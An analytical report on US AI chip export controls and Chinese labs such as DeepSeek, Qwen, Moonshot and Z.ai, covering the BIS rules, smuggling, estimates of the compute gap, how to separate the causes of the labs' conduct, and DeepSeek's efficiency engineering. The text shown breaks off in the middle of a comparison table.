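# How US Chip Denial Has Affected the Safety Conduct of Chinese AI Labs

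## What has the United States withheld, and how short of chips are Chinese labs?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the advanced chips that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, issues the restrictions. It has rewritten them several times, and in November 2026 it extended them to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. In this report, "chip denial" means the whole policy, including limits on sale, action against smuggling and limits on renting.

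The companies short of chips also make decisions that affect the risk of large-scale harm, such as how thoroughly to test a model before release, what protections to build in, whether to let anyone copy it, and what to promise governments and one another. A chip shortage could plausibly change any of these decisions. People disagree about whether it has, and about whether the world is safer or more dangerous as a result.

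Four Chinese developers figure most in that dispute. DeepSeek is a Hangzhou company backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer, and it has little interest in selling. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) found that one of its 47 job postings in June 2026 was for a sales role. Qwen is both a model family and the team that makes it at Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group. Moonshot is a startup that makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, makes the GLM models and relies on business customers for its income. It earned 73.7% of its 2025 revenue by running models on its customers' own machines.

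All four have released models with open weights, publishing the learned numbers inside each model so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Safeguards are the training and filters meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help, for example with a biological weapon. Global catastrophic risk is the chance of worldwide harm, such as from an engineered pandemic, a massive cyberattack or a loss of human control over AI systems.

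### What the chips do

A modern AI model is a file of many billions of numbers. To set those numbers during training, thousands of chips work through an enormous body of text in parallel, each computing small corrections. The chips must constantly exchange these corrections to keep the model consistent, so a good AI chip needs fast links to its neighbors as well as fast arithmetic. It also needs fast access to memory. In *Where the Chips Fall*, an account of the controls from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher compare the processor to a quick assembly-line worker who stands idle whenever parts arrive late. The industry's solution is high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked in layers close to the processor and delivers data more than 130 times as fast as traditional memory.

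Once the model works, the developer has to run it for users, a stage called inference. The chips must reread a large part of the model from memory to produce each fragment of an answer, so memory speed is especially valuable at this stage. Long conversations take more processing than short ones. Researchers also need chips for the trial runs they use to decide what to put into the next model. All this processing capacity is called compute, and whatever a lab uses to serve customers is unavailable for research.

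### The rules and their gaps, 2022 to 2026

BIS announced the first broad controls on October 7, 2022. It added high-end AI chips to its control list, required licenses for items bound for Chinese supercomputers, and restricted the machinery Chinese factories could use to make such chips. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives the reasons for the controls as weapons development, military decision-making and human rights abuses. The safety practices of Chinese AI developers were not among those reasons, so any effect on them is a by-product.

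The 2022 rule applied to a chip only if it exceeded thresholds for both processing power and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia, the American company that designs the leading AI chips, responded by making the A800 and H800 for China. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Nvidia cut the link speed to 400 gigabytes a second, below the limit of 600. The H800 was still a strong chip, and DeepSeek used it for its language model. Chinese firms could also get around the rule by buying weaker chips in bulk, ordering through subsidiaries abroad, or stockpiling. Terms that China's antitrust authority set in 2020 supported stockpiling by obliging Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors.

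A year later BIS closed the H800 route with a second rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on November 17, 2023. BIS dropped the link-speed test, extended controls to some chips with a third of the processing power previously required, and added a measure of processing power per unit of chip area. It also extended the license requirement to dozens more countries and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. Applications involving those companies faced a "presumption of denial," meaning that officials would refuse them by default. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned Nvidia about redesigning chips to get around the limits: "I'm going to control it the very next day."

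Nvidia still designed another chip for China, the H20. It has fewer processing cores than the H100 but keeps fast memory, so it suits inference well. BIS had been judging chips by their arithmetic performance, and the H20 was within the limit. Smuggling also continued. CSIS notes that investigative reporters found single orders worth more than $100 million, some of them for whole servers.

The third round of controls, on December 2, 2024, targeted memory. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* puts high-bandwidth memory first among the package's eight major actions. The restriction hurt China's chip industry more than it directly hurt its AI labs. Chinese factories had not mastered this grade of memory, and Huawei, China's main hope of replacing Nvidia, depended on Samsung's supplies for its best AI processors. BIS also added 140 companies to its Entity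 List, a blacklist of firms that need special licenses. It left off Changxin Memory Technologies, which leads China's effort to make this memory, so Changxin could go on buying American equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Under the second Trump administration, the United States has both tightened and loosened its controls on finished chips. In spring 2025 BIS required a license for the H20, which halted sales that had been legal. In August it approved sales on condition that the US government receive 15% of the proceeds. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then loosened controls on the H200, a far stronger chip. Since January 15, 2026, officials have reviewed applications to sell it to China case by case instead of presuming denial. The policy requires that shipments to China not exceed half of what the seller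 ships to American customers, that an independent US laboratory test the chips, and that the buyer screen remote users. But a Chinese company that wants H200s for a data center in a third country still faces a presumption of denial, and in June 2026 BIS confirmed that such shipments need a license, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

Chinese labs could still rent chips overseas. BIS had held in advisory opinions in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese lab could therefore legally use a chip in Malaysia that it could not have bought. The Biden administration tried to narrow this opening in January 2025 with its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, but the Trump administration announced that May that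 it would not enforce the rule. Renting drew new attention in 2026 when Moonshot released Kimi K3. By August, a US agency was mapping how Chinese firms rent Nvidia chips overseas (Stanciuc 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

The rule that followed took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the aim was to bring remote access into line with the limits on physical shipment. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who supplies advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, its standard measure of chip power, or roughly 750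 H200s. Operators cannot get under the threshold by spreading a customer across several sites that work as one, because the rule counts their combined compute. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have ninety days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. BIS also now requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers.

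Two gaps remain. Chinese companies may still build data centers inside the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*. The second gap is smuggling, which they estimate has brought more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips into China. That is about 750,000 to a million chips if each installed chip draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts.

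The public evidence from Nanos and colleagues is indirect. China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. Much of that gap has an innocent explanation, since China logs where goods were made, Taiwan logs where it sent them, and the customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell. Nanos and colleagues are persuaded by the price of servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia, which averages $350,000 to $450,000, far too much for ordinary machines. That is good evidence of a large illicit trade but weaker evidence for any particular total, which rests on the firm's private data. The trade has also become riskier. On November 23 the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese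 customers. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four countries in the region.

### How large the shortage is

The most useful recent estimates come from *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds of Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy. *Recursive Self-Denial* compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, and projects the gap under two policies. Under the "transactional" policy, Washington lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the big US cloud providers, and the United States has six times as much compute as Chinese firms in 2027. Under strict enforcement, Washington shuts down remote access and smuggling and revokes the H200 licenses, and the United States has twelve times as much.

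| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip output disappoints | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7x (the peak) | 5x | 3x |
| Strict enforcement | 12x | 17x | 5x |

American policy matters a great deal in this table if Chinese factories struggle, and much less if they succeed. Goujon and Reynolds think an inconsistent course between the two policies is most likely, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House will keep Washington from committing to either. The figures are ratios between countries, so they can widen even while a given Chinese lab's compute grows, because American companies are building faster.

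The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that Huawei would fall further behind Nvidia even if it made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Its output would equal about 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in the first year and 2% in the last, because Nvidia is improving its chips and increasing production faster. David Feith, in a text on the Hudson Institute's website, estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and thinks the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. Both texts argue for strict controls, and both compare Huawei with Nvidia. Neither comparison measures the gap between what Chinese and American labs can use, because Nvidia's chips go to the whole world and Chinese labs can, for now, use a great many of them.

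The labs' job postings suggest that they still rely on those chips. Wu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI reviewed 1,604 postings from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance and another startup, MiniMax. Their best guess is that Chinese labs use domestic chips fairly often for inference but rarely for the main training run of a large model. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, wanted an engineer to speed up its main inference system with Nvidia's software, but another of its postings gave priority to people who knew the chips of Huawei and Cambricon, a second Chinese designer. Z.ai told applicants that it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on domestic chips. That model has 16 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), which Wu and colleagues estimate is a tenth to a hundredth the size of the company's largest models.

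Job postings are good evidence of what skills a company wants, but they don't include chip counts. Wu and colleagues also found nothing in them about foreign cloud computing, which the November rule restricts. They did find that DeepSeek was hiring for a data center in Inner Mongolia and that Moonshot planned to combine rented capacity with its own.

Signs of strain are now easy to find at all four companies. In November 2026 DeepSeek began to ration free use of its chatbot. It cut off long conversations, capped daily use and limited the length of prompts to save computing power, according to *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026). Justin Lin, the head of Qwen, had said in January that serving customers takes most of his team's compute. Neither fact proves much about export controls alone, since American companies also ration free users and a popular product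 uses a lot of compute anywhere. But when a lab cannot buy more chips, it has to serve new customers with compute it would otherwise use for research.

Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas compute, according to unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai is already behind schedule. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November, and the new rule could push the launch into 2027. One of the same sources attributes the delay so far partly to OpenAI and Anthropic getting better at preventing distillation, in which a developer saves compute by training its model on a stronger model's answers. These private companies' defenses would hurt Z.ai even if Nvidia could sell to it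 freely.

Estimates of the capability lag, the time a Chinese model takes to match an American one, also combine the two pressures. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the lag could be up to nine months and names both export controls and the distillation crackdown. Meanwhile, Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, a smaller model with 750 billion parameters and a new design. The company claims it matches models three or four times its size.

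Beijing caused some of the shortage itself. The Congressional Research Service reports that after Washington cleared the H20 for sale in August 2025, the Chinese government raised security objections to it and effectively blacklisted another chip Nvidia had designed for China. In September, China's market regulator said Nvidia had breached the 2020 antitrust terms. Part of this may be bargaining, since Beijing has also reportedly pressed Washington to relax the controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei needs. But self-reliance in chips has been Chinese policy since 2014, long before the first of these controls, and in December 2026 Rhodium Group still described Beijing as trying to forgo American chips to promote self-reliance. A lab that goes without H20s because Beijing discourages the purchase is just as short of compute as one that Washington has refused, but American rules are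 at most an indirect cause of its shortage.

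## How can the effect of chip denial be told apart from other causes?

Even when American rules left a lab short of chips, the shortage may not explain what the lab did next. The effect of chip denial is the difference between what Chinese labs have done and what they would have done if they could have bought chips freely. Nobody can observe what they would have done, so any estimate needs a stand-in for it.

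The obvious baseline is the same labs' behavior before the controls, but there is hardly any to examine. The first broad controls came in October 2022, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT the following month. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes the two events as a double shock that sent Chinese developers rushing to build their own models. Alibaba released its first Qwen model in April 2023, and DeepSeek was founded that year. Almost everything these labs have done with language models therefore came after both events, and a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute ChatGPT's effects to the controls too.

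DeepSeek built a strong, cheap model under the controls, but it might have built an equally efficient one without them. People still often conclude that the controls caused such results. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), for instance, offers DeepSeek as an example of labs "adapting around hardware constraints rather than being inhibited by them." The causal link is even weaker for decisions that require no chips. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a lab from publishing a model it has already trained.

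Other writers explain the same conduct without mentioning the controls. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) gives five reasons for China's open weights: cheap training, prestige abroad, a wish to undercut American labs' revenue, state-backed capital, and the hope of getting users worldwide onto Chinese cloud services. Chip denial could still be a cause of the cheap training, since a lab short of chips has more reason to economize.

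### Rival explanations

A company whose models are behind has a reason to give them away however many chips it has, because few customers will pay for a second-best model but many will try a free one. *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, argues that Chinese developers won worldwide attention after ChatGPT by publishing their models, even though these were worse than the best American ones.

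Chinese labs also had an example to copy. Meta published the weights of its Llama models although export controls did not stop it from buying Nvidia's chips. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave a commercial reason. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) quotes him as saying that open software often becomes an industry standard, and that Meta can more easily add new inventions to its products when other companies build on its technology. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, many Chinese labs built their first models on Llama. Those labs may well have copied Meta's practice of publishing weights as well as its model design.

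Chinese state policy favored openness before the chip controls. Meinhardt and colleagues trace official support for open-source AI to a 2017 national plan. It is less clear how much this policy influenced the labs. DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state help, and ChinaTalk thinks officials took up the phrase "open source" after they saw companies doing well with it, then failed to back it with money. The state does fund AI more generally. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists state-guided investment funds, public computing centers and vouchers that reduce firms' compute costs. The vouchers make the effect of chip denial harder to isolate because they ease the shortage for the firms that receive them.

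Private money is much scarcer in China than in the United States. ChinaTalk estimates that Gulf investors have put about $100 million into MiniMax and Z.ai, compared with roughly $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. A lab with little money has to economize on chips and everything else, even if Nvidia can sell to it freely.

DeepSeek fits this explanation poorly. In July 2024 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer that the company's problem had never been money but was bans on advanced chips, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. That is good evidence of what DeepSeek lacked at the time, but weaker evidence of what it would have done differently with more chips. He also called open source more a cultural behavior than a commercial one, a motive that fits none of the economic explanations. By 2026 money had become a concern too. The Information reported that DeepSeek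 raised $7.4 billion that year, its first outside funding. In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, Liang says limited capital kept DeepSeek from paying for enough high-quality labeled data. The transcript is a translation of a leaked recording that Liang has not confirmed.

China's market for paid software is also weak, and ChinaTalk sees little sign that AI has made software any easier to sell there. A Chinese lab that gives its model away therefore loses less income than an American lab would.

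None of these causes rules out chip denial, and some may work together with it. Chan, interviewed by Scientific American about Moonshot's Kimi K3, says that limited compute does not fully explain why Chinese developers publish weights but does make publishing more attractive. Other companies can host the model, so it can spread even if Moonshot lacks the hardware to serve every user. The controls could also work partly through state policy. If Beijing promoted open models harder because Washington was withholding chips, a researcher who removes Beijing's influence from the analysis also removes part of the effect of the controls.

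### Counting copies of code

The best attempt to measure the response statistically is *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026). It uses records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code in folders called repositories. Anyone can copy, or "fork," a public repository into their own account, usually to modify it or build on it. Jin and colleagues compared weekly forks of repositories related to large language models, the technology behind chatbots, with forks of other software in the weeks around four American policy events.

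| Date | Event | Did it limit China's access to chips? |
|---|---|---|
| August 9, 2022 | CHIPS and Science Act | No, it subsidized American chipmaking |
| October 7, 2022 | First broad chip controls | Yes |
| October 17, 2023 | Controls on more types of chip | Yes |
| December 2, 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory | Mostly indirectly, by hampering Chinese chipmakers |

Interest in language models was growing everywhere, so simply comparing fork counts before and after each event would mislead. Jin and colleagues therefore used difference-in-differences. They measured how much forking by Chinese developers rose from its level in the week before each event, then subtracted the rise among American developers. Anything that raises forking equally in both countries, such as a popular new tool, cancels out. The remainder measures the effect of the event only if Chinese and American forking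 would otherwise have risen by the same amount.

Across the four events together, forks of language-model repositories rose by 0.143 per repository per week in the China series and by 0.012 in the US series:

0.143 − 0.012 = 0.131

For a thousand repositories, that means 143 extra forks a week from China and 12 from the United States, a gap of 131. These are absolute increases, so we cannot tell from them whether Chinese forking rose by a tenth or doubled.

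Something unrelated to the controls could still affect one country and not the other. China's National Day holiday takes up the first week of October. Many Chinese programmers were therefore off work just before the October 2022 controls, so their activity would have risen afterward even without the controls. Christmas and New Year fall a few weeks after the December 2024 event and reduce American activity.

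Jin and colleagues' second design, the triple difference, addresses this problem. They repeated the calculation for software unrelated to language models and subtracted that result from the first. Suppose, for illustration, that the China-US gap widened by 5 forks for language-model repositories and by 2 for other software. The 2 reflects whatever made Chinese programmers busier in general, and the remaining 3 is specific to language models. The headline figure of 0.131 is for language-model repositories only, without this subtraction, so holidays could account for part of it.

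Jin and colleagues found the largest divergence around the events that directly restricted advanced chips, as one would expect if the controls mattered. The study's short window also helps rule out other causes. Scarce capital, a weak software market and Meta's example change slowly, so they cannot easily explain a jump within a few weeks.

A chip shortage takes more than a few weeks to set in. Chinese companies had stockpiles, and the October 2023 rule did not take effect until a month after BIS announced it. So forks in the first weeks after an announcement are mostly a reaction to the news.

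A fork also shows only that a programmer took an interest in some code. A few executives decide whether Alibaba publishes a model or how long DeepSeek tests one, and they could make the same choices whether the country's programmers fork more code or less.

The way the study assigns forks to countries is a more serious weakness. Jin and colleagues used the hour of the day as a proxy for location. They assigned forks from hour 0 through hour 17 to China and the rest to the United States, which gives China 18 of the 24 hours. If those hours are in Coordinated Universal Time, GitHub's standard, a fork made in New York at 10 a.m. counts as Chinese, and so do almost all forks made in Europe and India during the working day.

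This uneven split could produce much of the reported gap by itself. If the controls had no effect and forking rose by the same total of 0.155 per repository per week, spread evenly around the clock, the China series would receive three-quarters of the rise, about 0.116, and the US series about 0.039. The gap would be nearly 0.08, more than half of what Jin and colleagues report. The rise they found was divided far more unevenly than three to one, so under this assumption the split does not explain the whole gap. But forking is not even around the clock, so the true distortion could be larger or smaller.

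The timing of the events also makes their effects hard to isolate. The August and October 2022 events are only about eight weeks apart, so with a window of five weeks on each side, the "before" period for the first chip controls includes part of the aftermath of the CHIPS Act. DeepSeek released its V3 model on December 26, 2024, a little over three weeks after the December event, which gave Chinese programmers good reason to copy language-model code that week whatever BIS had done. Adding more repositories to the data would not solve either problem, since they would all share the same four dates.

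### Counting research on efficiency

Jin and colleagues also looked at research papers posted on the preprint site arXiv through the end of 2025. They searched titles and abstracts for six kinds of work that save compute:

- compressing models
- fine-tuning them cheaply, by adjusting only a small share of their parameters
- running them faster
- training them with less compute
- using less memory
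- fitting them onto phones and other small devices

For each topic, Jin and colleagues subtracted the American count from the Chinese count in every quarter, then subtracted the gap from the third quarter of 2022, just before the controls. A positive number means that the Chinese count has risen relative to the American count since then. They report that China's relative emphasis increased in areas including efficient fine-tuning, faster inference, compression and work on small devices.

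"Emphasis" is too strong a word for this measure, because it uses raw counts instead of shares. Suppose that a tenth of AI papers in each country concern compression, and that each country starts with 1,000 AI papers a quarter. If China's total then doubles to 2,000 while America's grows to 1,200, China has 200 compression papers and the United States has 120. The gap has grown from zero to 80, although neither country has changed its emphasis. This is plausible, since Jin and colleagues show Chinese AI publications growing sharply relative to American ones. They also count each author separately, so a paper with ten authors in China adds ten to the Chinese total, and larger research teams would look like more research.

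The data begin in 2022, leaving at most three quarters to check whether the gap was already widening. Many of the search terms, such as those for faster text generation, describe techniques that any developer would want once chatbots became popular. Chinese researchers who write such papers may also not be short of chips. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) found that papers involving China at leading language-research conferences were more likely than average to be in the top fifth by reported chip capacity.

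Jin and colleagues called the June 2026 version of their study *U.S. Policies Unintentionally Accelerated China's Open AI Ecosystems* (2026), but they have since dropped "accelerated" from the title and now write that containment is "associated with" the changes they observed. The more cautious wording fits the evidence, which suggests that Chinese interest in open models rose around the time of the controls but can't show how much of the rise the controls caused. The study also doesn't measure safety-relevant conduct.

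### Three tests for claims about the labs

Another test, closer to the labs' own decisions, is whether conduct differs between Chinese firms with plenty of chips and those short of them. Both groups share a government, a home market and a position behind the Americans, so conduct caused by scarcity should be more common in the second group. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai face tighter limits than Alibaba, which has its own large cloud business. The difference may be growing, since big Chinese technology firms are increasingly buying Nvidia's restricted B300 chips directly, according to a Chinese press report summarized in Emerging Technology Observatory's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026).

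Firms with more chips usually also have more money and more products, and outsiders often don't know how many chips a lab has. DeepSeek publicly acknowledged having 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s. In 2024 ChinaTalk cited the analyst Dylan Patel's guess that the lab had access to more than 50,000 newer-generation chips. If Patel was right, DeepSeek was much less short of chips than it appeared.

Another test is whether conduct changes when Washington tightens or eases the controls. Washington has done both since 2025, and the latest tightening coincides with changes in company plans. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Tencent said in November that its next model would be late. Alibaba expected its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year.

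The timing test works only if nothing else changes at the same time, and often something does. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that American labs were clamping down on distillation that same month. Washington loosened its rules on the H200 in January, and by April Alibaba and Z.ai were keeping some new models closed. This sequence would be expected if scarcity encourages labs to publish weights, but ChinaTalk's explanation is that the labs needed income. DeepSeek's fundraising helps separate the two explanations because it relieved a shortage of money while chips stayed scarce. If DeepSeek abandoned a practice soon after the money arrived, a lack of money is a more likely cause of that practice than a lack of chips.

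If firms outside China with ample access to chips also behave this way, scarcity is not necessary to explain the conduct. Mistral, a French company that the controls do not target, used a compute-saving design called mixture of experts before DeepSeek's best-known models did. This design uses only part of the model for each piece of text. Meta, which faced no chip controls, published Llama's weights.

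This comparison works best for the period before January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* notes that American labs published open-weight models of their own afterward. Some of them may have been responding to Chinese competition. Firms can also publish open-weight models for different reasons. Meta wanted Llama to become a standard, while Moonshot may publish Kimi partly because it cannot serve all its potential users itself.

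## Did scarcity push Chinese labs toward efficiency research?

DeepSeek's engineers have published detailed accounts of how they built their models, and in a few places they give American restrictions as the reason for a design choice. That makes efficiency easier to study than the other disputed changes, because we can look at those choices instead of inferring motives from timing.

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 after training it on 2,048 H800s, a chip whose chip-to-chip links Nvidia had slowed to comply with the 2022 US export rule. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the model. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), published five months after the release, explains how the hardware shaped it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is a co-author of the 2025 paper.

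### Three savings that any lab would want

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short fragments of text. An ordinary "dense" model uses every parameter to process every token. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its parameters are in small sub-networks called experts. In nearly every layer, a router scores 256 experts for each token and sends the token to the top eight, while one shared expert processes every token. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token.

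Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. Two of them run the token through the model, and the other four work out how each parameter should change. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Training V3 on the same data with all 671 billion parameters active would have taken about 18 times as many operations. The real saving is smaller, since a dense model of that size would probably be better than V3. Existing dense models are a fairer comparison. Zhao and colleagues count 250 billion operations per token for V3 (their figure includes some work that the simple formula omits), 394 billion for Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and 2,448 billion for Meta's largest Llama.

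V3 also saves memory while it serves users. As a model writes, it stores data about every earlier token to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for each new token. DeepSeek trained V3 to compress this data, a method it calls multi-head latent attention. V3 needs 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 327 for the Qwen model and 516 for Llama. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, that is about 7 gigabytes instead of Llama's 52. An H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the compression lets each chip handle more long conversations at once.

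DeepSeek's third saving came from using smaller numbers. Developers usually train with 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of the heavy multiplication, which halves the memory they need and in theory doubles the speed. Eight bits can represent only 256 different values, so when numbers share a scale, one unusually large number can cause the others to round to almost zero. DeepSeek limited this error by giving each small group of numbers its own scale. It also found that the H800 added up 8-bit products too imprecisely, with errors of nearly 2% in one test, so it moved the running totals into more precise storage at short intervals. In trial runs, the model's prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version's.

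None of these techniques depends on a chip shortage. Google researchers had published a large mixture-of-experts design by 2021. Alibaba and Meta had their own, less drastic way of shrinking the key-value cache, the data a model stores for attention. Nvidia's software already supported 8-bit training, although DeepSeek-V3 was the first large open model to use it. The imprecise addition in 8-bit training affected Nvidia's whole Hopper generation, including the H100 that American labs were buying.

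### Working around slower links

The H800's main handicap was slow communication. Its links to other chips in the same server ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. Developers often split the arithmetic of a single layer across several chips, which must then exchange partial results at every layer. Zhao and colleagues report that DeepSeek avoided this in training because the slowed links made it inefficient, and instead put whole layers and whole experts on different chips.

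The controls explain less of V3's routing rule, its best-known adaptation. Without the rule, a token's eight experts could be on eight different servers. Links between servers are even slower than links inside a server, at about 50 gigabytes a second per chip in each direction compared with 200. DeepSeek sorted the experts into eight groups of 32, put each group on its own server, and let each token go to at most four servers. The token crosses to each of those servers once, then reaches the right chips over the faster internal links. If sending a token to one server takes time *t*, the worst case falls from 8*t* to 4*t*.

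This rule reduces traffic on the links between servers, which Nvidia had not slowed for China. On a full-speed H100, the internal links would be about nine times as fast as the external ones instead of four times, so the rule would help even more. A lab with unlimited H100s would have had the same reason to use it, though the need might have been less urgent.

Much the same is true of DualPipe, DeepSeek's schedule for keeping chips busy. Because V3's experts were spread across servers, its chips would otherwise have spent about as long exchanging data as computing. DualPipe feeds two streams of work through the chips from opposite ends, so that the chips compute on one stream while the other's data travels. DeepSeek also set aside 20 of each H800's 132 processing units to move data and wrote some of the code in Nvidia's low-level instruction language. The slower links probably made this laborious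 work more worthwhile, but Zhao and colleagues mostly attribute it to how this generation of servers is built.

"Insights into DeepSeek-V3" attributes the size of DeepSeek's cluster to the restrictions. The network design could connect 16,384 chips, but DeepSeek installed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints". The paper also calculates how much faster V3 could run on better hardware. On the links between DeepSeek's servers, communication alone limits V3 to about 67 tokens a second for each user. The limit would be about 1,200 on Nvidia's GB200 system, which joins 72 chips with much faster links and which American rules keep out of China. Both numbers are theoretical ceilings, but V3's efficiency techniques don't make up for an eighteenfold difference.

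### What the $5.6 million paid for

V3 became famous for its price. DeepSeek's own breakdown in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* assumes that an H800 rents for $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training (teaching it to answer well) | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

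The chip-hours are believable. Dividing the main run's 3.3 × 10^24 operations by its chip-hours gives about 340 trillion operations a second for each chip, roughly a third of the H800's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic. The whole job takes 57 days on 2,048 chips.

But the total covers only chip rental for one successful training run. DeepSeek states that it excludes earlier research and test runs. It also does not cover salaries, data or buying the chips, which would have cost about $61 million at an illustrative price of $30,000 each. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from a model in DeepSeek's R1 series, and the table does not list the cost of training that model.

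Test runs alone could take a lot of compute. Before relying on 8-bit arithmetic, DeepSeek tested it by training a model about the size of DeepSeek-V2, V3's predecessor, on roughly a trillion tokens. V2 has 21 billion active parameters, so training such a model once in 8 bits and once in 16 for comparison takes about 2.5 × 10^23 operations, or 8% of V3's main run, to test a single technique. Zhao and colleagues describe testing each technique on small models first because full-scale comparisons cost too much. A lab with 2,000 chips has to work this way, though it makes sense for any lab.

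### What the labs did with the savings

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a way to reduce the computation needed for long texts. Ordinary attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long takes about four times the computation. In V3.2, a small scoring component ranks the earlier tokens, and the main model then compares the new token with only the top 2,048, which is less than 2% of the preceding text at the 128,000th token. The scorer still processes every earlier token, but with far less computation. DeepSeek added this to an existing model by training it on another 944 billion tokens, about 6% of V3's original total, and found no substantial loss of quality.

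*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further by merging the notes on neighboring tokens. Some of V4's layers select from the merged notes, while others merge many more tokens into each note and read all the merged notes. With a million tokens of context, the larger version, V4-Pro, uses 27% as much computation per new token as V3.2 and 10% as much attention memory.

DeepSeek kept increasing its training compute even as it used these methods. It trained V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, on 33 trillion tokens. That comes to 9.7 × 10^24 operations, three times as many as V3. Post-training grew even faster, from 0.2% of pre-training's chip-hours for V3 to more than 10% of its cost for V3.2. DeepSeek attributed the remaining gaps in V3.2's knowledge of the world to "fewer total training FLOPs" (arithmetic operations) than leading American models had, and planned to fix them with more compute.

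V4 also dropped the limit on how many servers a token can reach. DeepSeek redesigned the way it spreads work across chips and tested the new communication code on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware. The code ran ordinary inference at least 1.5 times as fast as strong alternatives. So the part of V3 fitted most closely to H800 servers disappeared within two years, while mixture of experts, 8-bit arithmetic and compressed attention notes survived in some form. Making code run on Huawei chips is a more direct response to American policy than anything in V3's basic design, though Beijing's push for self-reliance also encourages it.

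The other Chinese labs have moved in the same direction, and so has at least one American lab with no shortage of chips.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 2024 | 236 billion | 21 billion | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
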